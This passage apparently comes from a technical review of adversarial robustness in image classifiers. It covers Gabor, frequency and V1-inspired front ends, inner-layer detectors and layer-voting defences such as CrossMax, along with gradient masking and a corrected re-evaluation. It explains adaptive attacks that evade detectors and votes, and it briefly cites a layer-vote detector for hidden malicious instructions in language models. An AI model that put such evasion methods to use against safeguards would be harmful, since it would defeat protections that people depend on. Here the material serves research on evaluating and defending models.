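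The finding also comes only from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Gavrikov and Keuper left out the first layers of ImageNet networks, which use larger filters. Across all layers, the difference between robust and ordinary filters was 0.55 on CIFAR-10, 0.16 on CIFAR-100 and 0.01 on ImageNet. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that the ImageNet networks were smaller and less robust, so the small difference may not be due to the photographs.

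At least on small pictures, adversarial training tends to replace striped filters with filters that pick out single points. This is only weak evidence against Gabor filters as a defence, because a 3 × 3 filter has little room for stripes anyway.

### Gabor layers with learned settings

Pérez and colleagues replaced up to the first three convolutional layers of ordinary networks with Gabor layers. The network learns $\sigma$, $\gamma$, $\lambda$, $\psi$ and the strength of each filter instead of learning every weight separately. Each group of settings, which they call a family, produces eight rotated filters. The layer applies each filter to each input channel, passes the results through ReLU and mixes them with a 1 × 1 convolution. The layer adds no noise, so noise can't explain any gain.

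They attacked the networks with 200 steps of PGD from ten random starting points. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255.

| Network and images | Ordinary first layers | Gabor layers |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 23.63% | 30.11% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 18.46% | 25.82% |
| VGG16, house numbers | 5.84% | 14.57% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 4.80% | 7.71% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 2.38% | 2.92% |
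| WideResNet, house numbers | 1.02% | 1.03% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 2.95% | 2.24% |

The large gains are all in VGG16s trained on small images. On ImageNet, the Gabor layers slightly lowered robust accuracy. Pérez and colleagues still count that result as a gain because the attack changed the network's answer on 94.46% of the images with Gabor layers, compared with 95.07% without them.

The baselines are suspicious. An undefended network normally scores close to 0% at this budget, as it did in several of the earlier studies, yet the ordinary VGG16 on CIFAR-10 kept 23.63%. Some scores even rose when the budget grew from 8/255 to 16/255, from 2.95% to 3.33% for the ordinary ImageNet network and from 2.24% to 3.15% for the Gabor version. Real robustness can't increase in this way, because every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255. The attack must have missed perturbations that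 fool these networks, so gradient masking may have inflated the scores of both the ordinary and the Gabor networks. Pérez and colleagues report no check for masking and no attack adapted to the Gabor layers.

They also compared different numbers of filter families on the test images. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1 was 80.04% with ordinary filters, 80.58% with two Gabor families and 62.98% with three. The choice between two and three families mattered far more than the switch to Gabor filters, and making that choice on the test set biases the result in the defence's favour.

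In a further experiment they tried to limit how much each filter can amplify a change. They derived an upper bound on the amplification, which for an upright 3 × 3 filter with $\gamma=1$ works out at

$$L=\left(1+2e^{-\sigma^2}\right)^2$$

This is 3.0 when $\sigma=1$ and 1.07 when $\sigma=2$. Pérez and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that rewards large values of $\sigma$. But a large $\sigma$ also makes the filter fade so quickly that only its central pixel is left, which happened to every filter in the digit network. At a budget of 0.2, accuracy rose from 7.94% to 22.69%.

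The most successful "Gabor" layer in that experiment had no stripes. Its filters looked like the single-point filters that Gavrikov and Keuper later found in adversarially trained networks. Thresholding suits handwritten digits especially well because almost every pixel is close to black or white. For the VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the same term added only about half a percentage point. The bound also leaves out the learned strength of each filter and the 1 × 1 convolution that follows, either of which could restore the amplification.

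### Splitting the image into spatial frequencies

Liao, Yeh and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain*, used a different set of fixed striped filters, the discrete cosine transform on which JPEG compression relies. Their front end cuts the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and computes 64 numbers for each block and colour channel:

$$D_{u,v}=\frac{c_uc_v}{4}\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7}B_{x,y}\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

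$B$ holds the pixel values, $c_0=1/\sqrt2$, and every other $c_u$ is 1. The indices $u$ and $v$ set how quickly the pattern varies across and down the block. $D_{0,0}$ is proportional to the block's average brightness, and high indices correspond to fine detail. The resulting 192 channels replace the first few convolutional layers.

This step can't weaken a perturbation by itself, because the transform is reversible and preserves the perturbation's Euclidean length. Any robustness has to come from the layers that follow. Those layers also differ from the ordinary network, because the front end removes several trainable layers and reduces each 8 × 8 block to one position.

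Liao, Yeh and colleagues attacked the pixels with 100 steps of PGD, using budgets of 0.003 and 0.01, or about 0.8/255 and 2.6/255. These are the robust accuracies at the larger budget:

| Network | Images | Ordinary first layers | Frequency layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Imagenette | 14.4% | 31.4% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10, enlarged | 24.1% | 26.4% |
| DenseNet | Imagenette | 25.6% | 28.2% |
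| DenseNet | CIFAR-10, enlarged | 0.8% | 18.5% |

The frequency layer helped in every case, but the gain ranged from 2 to 18 percentage points. To find the source of the gain, the researchers mixed the fixed filters with learned ones, and they attributed it mainly to the low frequencies. That seems reasonable, because an attack can change faint, fine texture more easily than broad areas of light and dark. It doesn't explain why the same layer helps one architecture so much more than another on the same images.

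They also tailored an attack to the defence by perturbing the frequencies directly. When each frequency value could change by at most 0.01, accuracy fell to 5.6% or below for every network and dataset. But this wasn't a fair test, because a small change in the frequencies can change the pixels a lot. Even with a frequency limit of 0.003, pixel values could change by as much as 0.122, or 31/255. A fair test would search over the frequencies but clip the resulting pixel changes to the usual budget.

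Perturbations made for an ordinary VGG11 also reduced accuracy less in the networks with a frequency layer. At a budget of 0.1, for example, the ResNet18 kept 72.2% accuracy with the frequency layer and 52.2% without it. But because the VGG11 has ordinary first layers, its perturbations would be expected to work better against other ordinary networks.

### Copying the primary visual cortex

The most influential front end of this kind is VOneNet, which Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs*. They first measured how well the activations of each of 30 networks predicted the responses of 102 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of macaques. Networks that predicted these responses better also kept more accuracy under very small attacks (correlation 0.85). The adversarially trained networks predicted the responses best,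 but the correlation was still 0.73 without them.

Dapello and colleagues then replaced the first block of a network with a model of V1, in three steps:

1. A fixed bank of Gabor filters produces 512 channels. The filters' orientations, widths and sizes follow distributions measured in macaques.
2. Half of the channels imitate simple cells and pass through ReLU. The other half imitate complex cells, which combine two Gabor filters a quarter of a stripe-cycle apart, so that the response depends less on exactly where the stripes fall.
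3. Each output receives random noise with a variance equal to its activation, as in real neurons. The noise stays on during training and testing.

A trainable 1 × 1 convolution and the rest of an ordinary network follow.

On ImageNet, this V1 front end raised a ResNet50's average accuracy over six attack settings from 16.4% to 51.1%, close to the 52.3% of an adversarially trained ResNet50. Accuracy on clean images was 75.6% for the ordinary network, 71.7% with the front end and 62.4% after adversarial training. This looked like a real advance, because the front end nearly matched adversarial training on these attacks and lost much less clean accuracy.

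Dapello and colleagues accounted for the noise in their attack by averaging the gradient over ten noise samples at every step of PGD, a standard way to attack a random defence. More steps always did more damage, and larger budgets eventually brought accuracy down to 0%, as expected if the gradients are useful. The weakness of the comparison was its small budgets. For attacks that limit the change in each pixel value, they were 1/1020 and 1/255, so even the larger one was a quarter of the usual 4/255.

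Removing one component at a time showed that the noise contributed most to the gain. Without it, average accuracy under attack fell by 30.6 points to about 20.5%, only 4 points above the ordinary ResNet50. Removing the complex cells lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, and removing the finest stripes lowered it by 3.8. Drawing the Gabor settings from uniform distributions instead of macaque distributions made no measurable difference, so a close match to the monkeys' filters can't be essential.

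When Dapello and colleagues added the same noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet50, without the filters, they got less than half of the full improvement on attacks and natural corruptions combined. The filters and the noise therefore work better together than one would expect from their separate effects. In another test, they trained the network with noise but switched it off for the attack and the final answer, and more than half of the gain remained. Most of the benefit came from later layers that had learned to cope with noisy input. Liu and colleagues achieved something similar by injecting noise into the early layers of a VGG-16.

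### Why noise fails at larger budgets

A rough calculation shows why noise might protect against tiny perturbations but not ordinary ones. A typical unit in the V1 model has an average activation of 0.324, so its noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.324}\approx0.57$, which is larger than the activation. If the unit is responding to faint texture with an amplitude of 0.1, the filter bound limits an attack at 1/255 to shifting the activation by 3.9%, or about 0.013, which the noise hides in a single unit.

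But a later neuron can sum many units. Over $N$ units, an attacker's coordinated shifts add up to $0.013N$, while independent noise grows only to about $0.57\sqrt N$. The attack exceeds the noise at around 2,000 units. At 8/255 each shift is eight times as large, so about 30 units are enough. The V1 model has 1.6 million units. An attacker can't shift them all by the maximum amount at once, so the real thresholds would be higher, but multiplying the budget by eight still divides the number of units needed by 64.

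Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, tested the V1 front end with a small three-layer network behind it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They attacked it with 20 steps of PGD, again averaging each gradient over ten noise samples, and with a version of AutoAttack for random defences. They also tested a scattering transform, a standard fixed set of wavelets (striped filters at several scales) that needs no data from monkeys.

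| First layer | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 Gabor filters with V1 noise | 58.66% | 9.47% | 27.57% |
| V1 Gabor filters, no noise | 64.42% | 0.93% | 0.00% |
| Fixed random filters with V1 noise | 68.26% | 0.07% | 11.26% |
| Wavelets with uniform noise | 46.12% | 24.84% | 39.88% |
| Wavelets, no noise | 76.44% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Ordinary layer, adversarial training | 58.07% | 31.49% | 26.18% |

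At this budget, the full V1 front end did no better than guessing among ten classes. Neither the filters nor the noise alone gave useful robustness, which agrees with the finding that they depend on each other.

AutoAttack is usually the stronger test, but it was much less effective than PGD against the noisy networks. Each attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lower score is the one to use. In the AutoAttack column, the V1 front end scores slightly above adversarial training, but PGD reduced the front end's accuracy to below 10%.

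The wavelets with noise reached 24.84% by the lower of the two scores, close to 26.18% for adversarial training, but they lost 12 percentage points of clean accuracy. Averaging over more than ten noise samples, or running more than 20 steps, might lower their score further. Su and Kempe's result still shows that the biological details aren't necessary, since generic wavelets with plain noise did better than a careful copy of the cortex.

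### Adding a retina

Visual signals pass through the retina and a relay station in the brain called the lateral geniculate nucleus before they reach V1. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, added a model of these stages in front of the V1 filters and called the result EVNet. They tested it on pictures with blur, noise and other natural corruptions, but not on adversarial attacks. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, redesigned EVNet and included adversarial attacks in their tests.

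The new stage first subtracts the picture's average brightness and divides by it. Then it applies filters that compare a small central spot with its surroundings:

$$w(x,y)=e^{-(x^2+y^2)/r_c^2}-\frac{k_s}{k_c}\,e^{-(x^2+y^2)/r_s^2}$$

$r_c$ and $r_s$ are the radii of the centre and the surround, and $k_s/k_c$ is the strength of the surround relative to the centre. Three channels compare colours, and a fourth does not use colour. The stage then divides each response by the local contrast and adds noise. Piper and colleagues reduced the noise in the V1 stage so that the total noise stayed at the level seen in real V1 neurons.

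They attacked 5,000 ImageNet images with 64 steps of PGD and included a retrained VOneNet, so this is the most useful recent re-evaluation of that design. All three networks in the table use a ResNet50 behind the front end.

| Budget | Ordinary ResNet50 | VOneNet | EVNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1020 | 23.4% | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| 1/255 | 0.4% | 30.4% | 38.8% |
| 4/255 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| 16/255 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

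The improvement at 1/255 is large, but at the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 both front ends fail on almost every picture. For comparison, the adversarially trained ImageNet networks that Gavrikov and Keuper collected averaged 30.8% accuracy against AutoAttack at 4/255. Piper and colleagues report running several checks for gradient masking, and the steady fall in accuracy to 0% also suggests that their attack worked.

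Averages over many budgets make the front ends look more competitive. Over twelve settings, from barely measurable perturbations to very large ones, EVNet averaged 28.3% and an adversarially trained ResNet50 averaged 31.3%. On clean images, EVNet scored 70.4% and the ResNet50 scored 62.4%. Someone who expects only the smallest perturbations might reasonably prefer EVNet, but an attacker who can use perturbations of 4/255 has no reason to limit them to 1/255.

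Piper and colleagues also tested variants of EVNet with parts removed, using only the smaller budgets. The complete version averaged 53.8%. Without the V1 stage it averaged 51.8%, so the Gabor filters add little once the retina-like filters and their noise are in place. Without the new noise source it averaged 48.5%, but this understates the role of noise because the researchers strengthened the noise in the V1 stage to compensate. No variant removed all the noise, so the experiment can't separate the effects of EVNet's filters and noise as clearly as the earlier tests did for VOneNet.

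### Front ends combined with adversarial training

Dapello and colleagues suggested that a fixed front end might add to the benefit of other defences. Piper and colleagues combined EVNet with PRIME, which trains on randomly altered pictures, and EVNet's average over the twelve attack settings rose from 28.3% to 30.7%. PRIME doesn't use adversarial examples, so the more relevant test would be to combine a fixed V1 or retina stage with adversarial training at 4/255.

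The retraining experiments do not rule that out, since freezing five ordinary convolutions lowered the robust accuracy of Bakiskan and colleagues' ResNet by only about five points. Hand-designed filters that preserve the strong edges might lower it less, or even raise it.

Pérez and colleagues came closest to testing this, although their Gabor filters were trainable. They adversarially trained a VGG16 on CIFAR-10, once with Gabor layers and the term that limits amplification, and once without either. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 44.02% with them and 41.95% without. This two-point gain is small enough that a stronger attack or a second training run could erase it. If the gain is real, the Gabor layers and the term would still add only modestly to adversarial training, which accounted for most of the robustness in both networks.

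## Using inner layers to detect attacks or outvote the last layer

Other defences use the network's inner layers. Under a standard attack, the middle layers often still contain evidence for the true class even when the final output is wrong. A defence can treat this disagreement as a sign of an attack and reject the image, or it can take a vote among the inner layers to choose the label. Both methods work well against attackers who target only the final output. In networks without adversarial training, most of the protection disappears once the attacker also targets the detector or the vote.

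### Detecting a jump between layers

*A Few Large Shifts* describes a detector that looks for sudden growth in an image's perturbation. Let $d_k$ be the squared distance between the activations for an original image and its altered version at layer $k$, divided by the number of activations in that layer. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the amplification from one layer to the next is

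$$A_k=\frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k}$$

The researchers first measured this ratio for harmless changes (random crops, flips and noise) and used the results to set a limit for each step between layers. They then attacked two ResNets and two VGGs, each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. At least one step exceeded its limit for 87.5% of the attacked images, compared with 3.6% of the harmlessly altered ones. On average, the largest ratio for an attacked image made up 70% of the sum of that image's ratios.

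Part of the first difference is to be expected, because a successful attack's small change to the pixels has to grow at some layer to change the label, while flipping a picture changes its pixels a great deal but usually doesn't change the label. Random noise of the same size as the attack is a fairer comparison than flipping.

The 70% figure also overstates how concentrated the growth is, because the distances are squared. Suppose a perturbation grows tenfold at one step and doubles at each of four others. The squared ratios are 100, 4, 4, 4 and 4, so the tenfold step accounts for 86% of their sum. But it accounts for only 45% of the total 160-fold growth when measured on a logarithmic scale.

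A working detector has no clean copy of the image to compare with, so it needs another way to notice a jump. The researchers trained small networks on clean images to reconstruct each inner layer's activations from those of the last hidden layer. If the inner and late activations don't fit together in the usual way, the reconstruction fails. With $e_k$ as the squared error at layer $k$, and $n$ layers to reconstruct, the score is

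$$\big(\log n-H(\sigma(e))\big)\,\log\Big(\tfrac1n\sum_k e_k\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the softmax function and $H$ is the entropy, which is highest when the errors are equal. The first factor is therefore large when the errors are concentrated in a few layers, and the second grows with the average error. For four layers, the score is 0 if the errors are 1, 1, 1 and 1, and about 1.4 if they are 1, 1, 8 and 1.

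A second score covers the output layer, which the first can't test. To compute it, the detector alters the image slightly in a few learned ways and compares the change in the prediction with the change in the inner activations. The prediction for an attacked image is often unusually easy to change. The detector combines both scores.

The usual measure of such a detector is the AUC, the probability that a random attacked image gets a higher score than a random clean one, which is 50% for guessing. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110, the combined detector reached 99.99% for AutoAttack and 95.95% for Square, an attack that needs no gradients. On ImageNet, it reached 99.99% for PGD and 91.19% for the Carlini–Wagner attack. Deep k-nearest neighbours, an older method that compares an image's inner activations with those of training images, reached 51–62% on the same CIFAR-10 tests.

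### Attackers who know about the detector

In those tests, the attacker didn't know the detector existed. The researchers also ran adaptive attacks, which have to both fool the classifier and keep the detector's score low. They counted the system as successful if the classifier was still right *or* the detector raised an alarm, so robust accuracy here is a looser measure than usual. It covers only images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the alarm threshold set to give false alarms on 5% or 50% of clean images.

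| Attack | 5% false alarms | 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| SimBA, which queries the classifier and ignores the detector | 97.62% | 97.85% |
| Orthogonal-PGD, which targets both | 33.70% | 80.77% |
| PGD that also lowers the detector's score | 20.72% | 68.53% |

The paper presents the SimBA result as a check for gradient masking, since SimBA needs no gradients. The result checks only the classifier, though, because SimBA is not designed to evade the detector.

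The last row gives the most damaging of three versions of the attack, which differed in the weight given to avoiding detection. At a false alarm rate of 25%, robust accuracy was 54.3% with the smallest weight and 44.5% with the largest. An even larger weight might have lowered it further.

Even so, the detector did better than older ones at this budget. With 5% false alarms, Orthogonal-PGD reduced four of them to 0%, including DLA, which also uses inner activations. The attacker's two aims do conflict to some extent. For 99.8% of successful PGD images, the small change that would most increase the classifier's loss would also increase the reconstruction score.

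A detector with a 50% false-alarm rate is useless in practice, and even 5% can be too high when attacks are rare. If a service checks 100,000 pictures and 100 of them are attacked, a 5% rate produces about 5,000 false alarms, against at most 100 correct ones. *A Few Large Shifts* also reports that a threshold set on one kind of picture can flag far too many clean pictures of another kind, although resetting it on the new pictures brought the false-alarm rate back to about 5%.

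### Comparing an image's path with each class's path

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, used a simpler test. They averaged the activations of each class's training images after every block, which gives a sequence of class centres through the network. For a new image, they measured how closely its activations point in the same direction as each centre and added up the results:

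$$S_c=\sum_l \omega_l\cos\big(h_l(x),\mu_{c,l}\big)$$

Here $h_l(x)$ contains the image's activations after block $l$, $\mu_{c,l}$ is the centre of class $c$ at that block, and $\omega_l$ is the block's weight. A clean image should stay close to the centres of one class in every block. If an attack makes the network classify a dog as a car, the image is close to the dog centres in early blocks and the car centres in later ones, so it matches neither class well overall. The detector flags an image if its highest $S_c$ is below a threshold.

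On CIFAR-10, the method detected 80.28% of attacked images with a ResNet-20, and Sun and colleagues report 82.8% detection accuracy with a ResNet-18. The only attack tested was 20-step AutoPGD at 8/255, aimed at the ordinary output.

The inner layers then relabelled the flagged images, with blocks 2, 3 and 4 each voting for the class with the nearest centre. This raised robust accuracy from about 5% to 44.17% for the ResNet-20 and 46.1% for the ResNet-18. Adversarial training gave 52.94% and 50.74%, respectively.

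The repair lowers accuracy on clean images more than it should with a good detector. In the ResNet-18, clean accuracy fell from 92.24% to 80.01%. Only flagged images can get a new label, so the detector must have flagged at least 12% of the clean images.

Sun and colleagues' evidence can't support their conclusion that ordinary networks have an inherent robustness that others have overlooked. They chose the threshold using attacked images and picked the three blocks that classified attacked images best, so the method was fitted to this one attack. They also didn't aim an attack at those blocks. Their result is close to the 40% that Su and colleagues got by matching attacked images to class means in an early layer, and it has the same weakness.

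### Letting the layers vote

*REGroup* (Tiwari, Madan and colleagues, 2020) introduced an earlier voting method that uses the last five layers of ImageNet networks. Each layer ranks all thousand classes by how well the image's pattern of activations matches that of the class's training images. Under a voting rule called the Borda count, a class earns one point from each layer for every class ranked below it, and the class with the most points wins.

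Tiwari and colleagues tested the vote on attacked images that the ordinary output misclassified. With a ResNet-50 and PGD at 4/255, the vote was right for 48% of them. When the attack had to make the network at least 90% confident in the wrong class, with no limit on the perturbation, the vote was right for only 21%. The stronger attack on the output therefore made more of the votes wrong, even though it didn't target them. Tiwari and colleagues argue that their good results against gradient-free attacks rule out gradient masking. But those attacks also targeted the ordinary output, so the results can't show how hard the vote itself is to attack.

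Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed CrossMax to resist an attacker who concentrates on one layer. Averaging the layers' logits is risky because one extreme value can decide the result. Suppose three layers have these logits for three classes, and an attack has made the third layer extremely confident:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer B | 3 | 1 | 0 |
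| Layer C | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Average | 1.67 | 1 | 3 |

The average picks class 3, although two of the three layers favour class 1. CrossMax works in three steps:

1. Subtract each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits. The rows become [0, −1, −2], [0, −2, −3] and [−9, −8, 0].
2. For each class, subtract the highest value that any layer now gives it. These values are 0, −1 and 0, so only the second column changes. The rows become [0, 0, −2], [0, −1, −3] and [−9, −7, 0].
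3. Take the median for each class. The medians are 0, −1 and −2, so class 1 wins.

In this example, the median of the original logits would also pick class 1. The two subtractions mattered more in a test with ten separately trained ResNet18s. At 4/255, robust accuracy was 4% with the plain median and 22% with CrossMax. With the subtractions in the opposite order, it was 0%.

The second subtraction sets every class's best score to zero. As a side effect, a class can win because its scores are similar across layers, even if they are all low. Suppose that after step 1, three layers' scores for four classes are [0, −1, −1, −5], [−1, 0, −1, −5] and [−1, −1, 0, −5]. Class 4 comes last in every layer, but it wins because its final median is 0 and the others' are −1. This must be rare on clean images, because adding the layer vote to a ResNet152 lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only two points.

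To combine votes from the layers of one network, Fort and Lakshminarayanan replaced the median with a high-ranking score for each class, usually the third highest. The median would give too much influence to early layers, which classify less accurately.

### How much the layer vote contributed

The full defence also changes the network's input. It shrinks the picture to 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, enlarges the copies and stacks them into a 12-channel image. Each copy gets random noise, a small random shift, and slight changes in contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan fine-tuned a ResNet152 on these stacks without adversarial training and tested it at 8/255 with the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences.

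| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-resolution input alone | 41.44% | 25.00% |
| The same, with a layer vote | 53.12% | 46.29% |
| Multi-resolution input, with a vote among three saved states of one network | 67.97% | 47.66% |
| Vote among three networks, each with its own layer vote | 71.88% | 48.16% |

The layer vote alone added 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100. But a vote among three saved states of the same network, without the layer vote, added 27 and 23 points. On CIFAR-10, the last two rows differ by five of the 128 test images. The inner layers therefore contributed little to the headline figures of about 72% and 48%.

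The layer vote was much weaker without the multi-resolution input. In an ordinary ResNet152 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, CrossMax kept some robust accuracy for perturbations of up to 5/255, compared with about 3/255 for the final output alone.

The network's randomness probably raises the headline figures too. The same results table gives lower accuracies after the suite's two attacks, 68.75% on CIFAR-10 and 37.32% on CIFAR-100 for the strongest version. The likely reason is that an image counts as beaten during an attack once the network gets it wrong, while the headline figures come from showing the attacked images to the network again with new random noise, so some get the right label by luck.

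Fort and Lakshminarayanan compared their results with RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In August 2024, the leading networks had robust accuracies of 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, both after adversarial training. The two sets of figures aren't comparable, because RobustBench accepts only networks that always give the same output for the same image. Its standard attacks are unreliable against random ones. If the figures were comparable, coming close to the leader on one dataset and beating the leader on the other without adversarial training would have been a major advance.

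### Gradient masking

A defence can score well against PGD without making the network harder to fool. Suppose a developer multiplies all of a trained network's logits by 1,000. The order of the classes stays the same, so every image that fooled the network before still fools it. But for most correctly classified images, the softmax probability of the right class is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, and the gradient of the loss becomes zero. PGD, which follows this gradient, then barely moves from its starting point, and the measured robust accuracy could be close to 100%.

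Random noise in the input can also mask gradients, by making the gradient point in a different direction each time the attacker computes it. CrossMax adds to the attacker's difficulty because the score for each class depends on only a few layers at a time, and which layers those are changes with the image. Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw this as a strength. It makes the defence harder to attack with gradients, but that alone doesn't mean that fewer images fool it.

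One warning sign is accuracy that stays level or rises as the perturbation budget grows, as it did for some of the Gabor networks. Another is an attack without gradients doing better than one with them. A third is an attack made for a simplified copy of the defence working better than a direct attack on the defence.

Zhang and colleagues, who re-evaluated the CrossMax defence, found further signs. They plotted the loss for small changes around an image and got a spiky surface, which became much smoother when they fixed the random noise. They also rebuilt the last layer so that every test image was certain to have a fooling image nearby. A sound attack should nearly always succeed on this version, but the original attack code succeeded only 60% of the time.

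Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also looked for masking by removing parts of CrossMax. Robust accuracy didn't collapse, which reassured them. However, every variant kept the random input, so masking from that source would have affected all of them.

They also noted that attacks on their network produce recognisable pictures. An attack towards "apple" that starts from a plain grey image draws something like an apple. Robust networks often behave this way, but Zhang and colleagues note that a network that does so isn't necessarily robust. An earlier defence, ME-Net, also produced recognisable changes but turned out to have little robustness.

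### The re-evaluation and its correction

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with the publicly released code. They combined existing methods into an attack that averages over the randomness and avoids the part of the vote that hides the gradients. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images at 8/255.

| Test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
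| Long run of standard PGD | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Adaptive attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Even ordinary PGD reduced robustness more than AutoAttack did when PGD was run for longer. The adaptive attacks removed most of the remaining robustness, and a stronger attack might remove more.

These are corrected results. The first version of the evaluation, in November 2024, reported robust accuracy near zero, but its attack had exceeded the perturbation limit of 8/255. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the limit from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The perturbation reached 15.8/255 after the second round and 23.6/255 after the third, and could in principle have grown to 160/255. In one example it was 83/255, which is easily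 visible.

Fort found the bug in December 2024, and the team promptly acknowledged it. They published a corrected evaluation that credits Fort and includes results from a second group that had tested the defence independently. In the team's own corrected attack, one program saves the attacked images and a separate program checks them.

Fort also argues that the defence is better than the re-evaluation suggests, because the released code was a demonstration version. In a preliminary test of a stronger version that used votes from all 54 layers, Fort measured more than 20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 under correctly bounded adaptive attacks. That is well above 13.6%, but less than half of the original 48%. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the strongest models from the first paper, because neither the models nor their training code was public.

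According to Fort, some successful attacks shouldn't count as failures of the network, because they also change what people see. At a lecture, Fort showed an attacked image of a house that the network had labelled as a road and one of the sea that it had labelled as a mountain. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience agreed with the network. CIFAR-100 images are only 32 pixels wide, so a few may be ambiguous enough for an attack to change what people see. Two chosen examples can't show how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues found that some of their successful perturbations had no recognisable meaning.

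Jabary's (2025) master's thesis, *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, reproduced the defence on CIFAR-10 and reached a similar conclusion. Without adversarial training, accuracy could drop close to zero under PGD aimed at the final or inner layers. Attacks aimed at the vote itself did little damage. This is another likely sign of masking, because an attacker who can target the vote should be able to damage it at least as much as one who targets a single layer.

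### Fooling enough layers at once

A vote does guarantee something, though less than one might hope. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) gives a formal version for language models, where a vote among layers decides whether a text contains hidden malicious instructions. Suppose the decision changes only if at least $\Gamma$ layers change theirs, and let $R_i$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes layer $i$. If $R_{(\Gamma)}$ is the $\Gamma$-th smallest of these values, then no perturbation with

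$$\|\delta\|<R_{(\Gamma)}$$

can change the decision, because it is too small to change more than $\Gamma-1$ layers. With three layers that need perturbations of 1, 2 and 6, and a majority of two, the system is safe against anything smaller than 2.

This value is a lower bound, although *Beyond Over-Refusal* treats it as the exact limit. A perturbation of size 2 might change the second layer without changing the first, so changing both at once could take a larger perturbation. Layer-voting defences rely on this possible increase in size. The proposition measures changes in the activations, but the same argument works for pixels.

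For image classifiers, the guaranteed part is too small to help. An attack at 8/255 could reduce the accuracy of any tested probe in the ResNet152 to zero, so the guarantee ends below the usual budget for nearly every image. Beyond that point, the defense depends on how much harder it is to fool several layers together than to fool one. By the earlier estimate, fooling three unrelated groups of layers takes about $\sqrt3$ times the budget needed for one. If 3/255 is enough for the final output, roughly 5.2/255 would be enough for all three. That is close to the 5/255 at which CrossMax still kept some accuracy on an ordinary ResNet152, although the match may be partly luck. The vote raises the budget an attack needs, but 8/255 is still enough. Layers that disagree when only the output is attacked may therefore agree when all of them are attacked.

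Combining whole networks doesn't avoid the problem either. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) combined several image encoders in models that answer questions about pictures, and found that the least robust encoder limited the whole system. *CEAR* (2026) compared ways of combining separate classifiers to get a provable guarantee. A type of median worked best for small perturbations of handwritten digits. On Tiny ImageNet, where the classifiers were less confident, giving more weight to the more reliable ones was almost always better. A median protects against one extreme vote, but it discards useful information when only a few classifiers are reliable.

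### Reading inner layers after adversarial training

Inner layers might be more useful in a network that is already robust, because an attacker then has less of the budget left for a second target. Fort and Lakshminarayanan added a little single-step adversarial training to their defence, and its robust accuracy rose to 78.13% on CIFAR-10 and 51.28% on CIFAR-100. Jabary's networks also lost little accuracy under PGD after light adversarial training combined with added noise and shuffled resolutions. Zhang and colleagues tested only networks without adversarial training, so their results don't show how much of this gain is real. The adversarially trained versions still use the random input and the vote that masked the gradients, so there is reason to expect a large drop in accuracy under a suitable attack.

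*A Few Large Shifts* reports an even larger effect. With an adversarially trained classifier, the detector and classifier together had a robust accuracy of 93.3% at 5% false alarms, compared with 20.7% with the ordinary classifier under the same attack. The classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained misclassified, under attack, nearly half of the images it otherwise got right. If the adversarially trained classifier here was about as robust on its own, the detector caught about 86% of the successful attacks, compared with only about a fifth with the ordinary classifier.

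The two defences may reinforce each other. Or the attack may have got stuck trying to fool the classifier and evade the detector at once, and so fooled the classifier less often than an attack on the classifier alone would have. Reporting how many images fooled the classifier, and what share of those the detector missed, would show which explanation is right. A stronger test would start from images that already fool the robust classifier and then try to lower the detector's score while keeping the label wrong.
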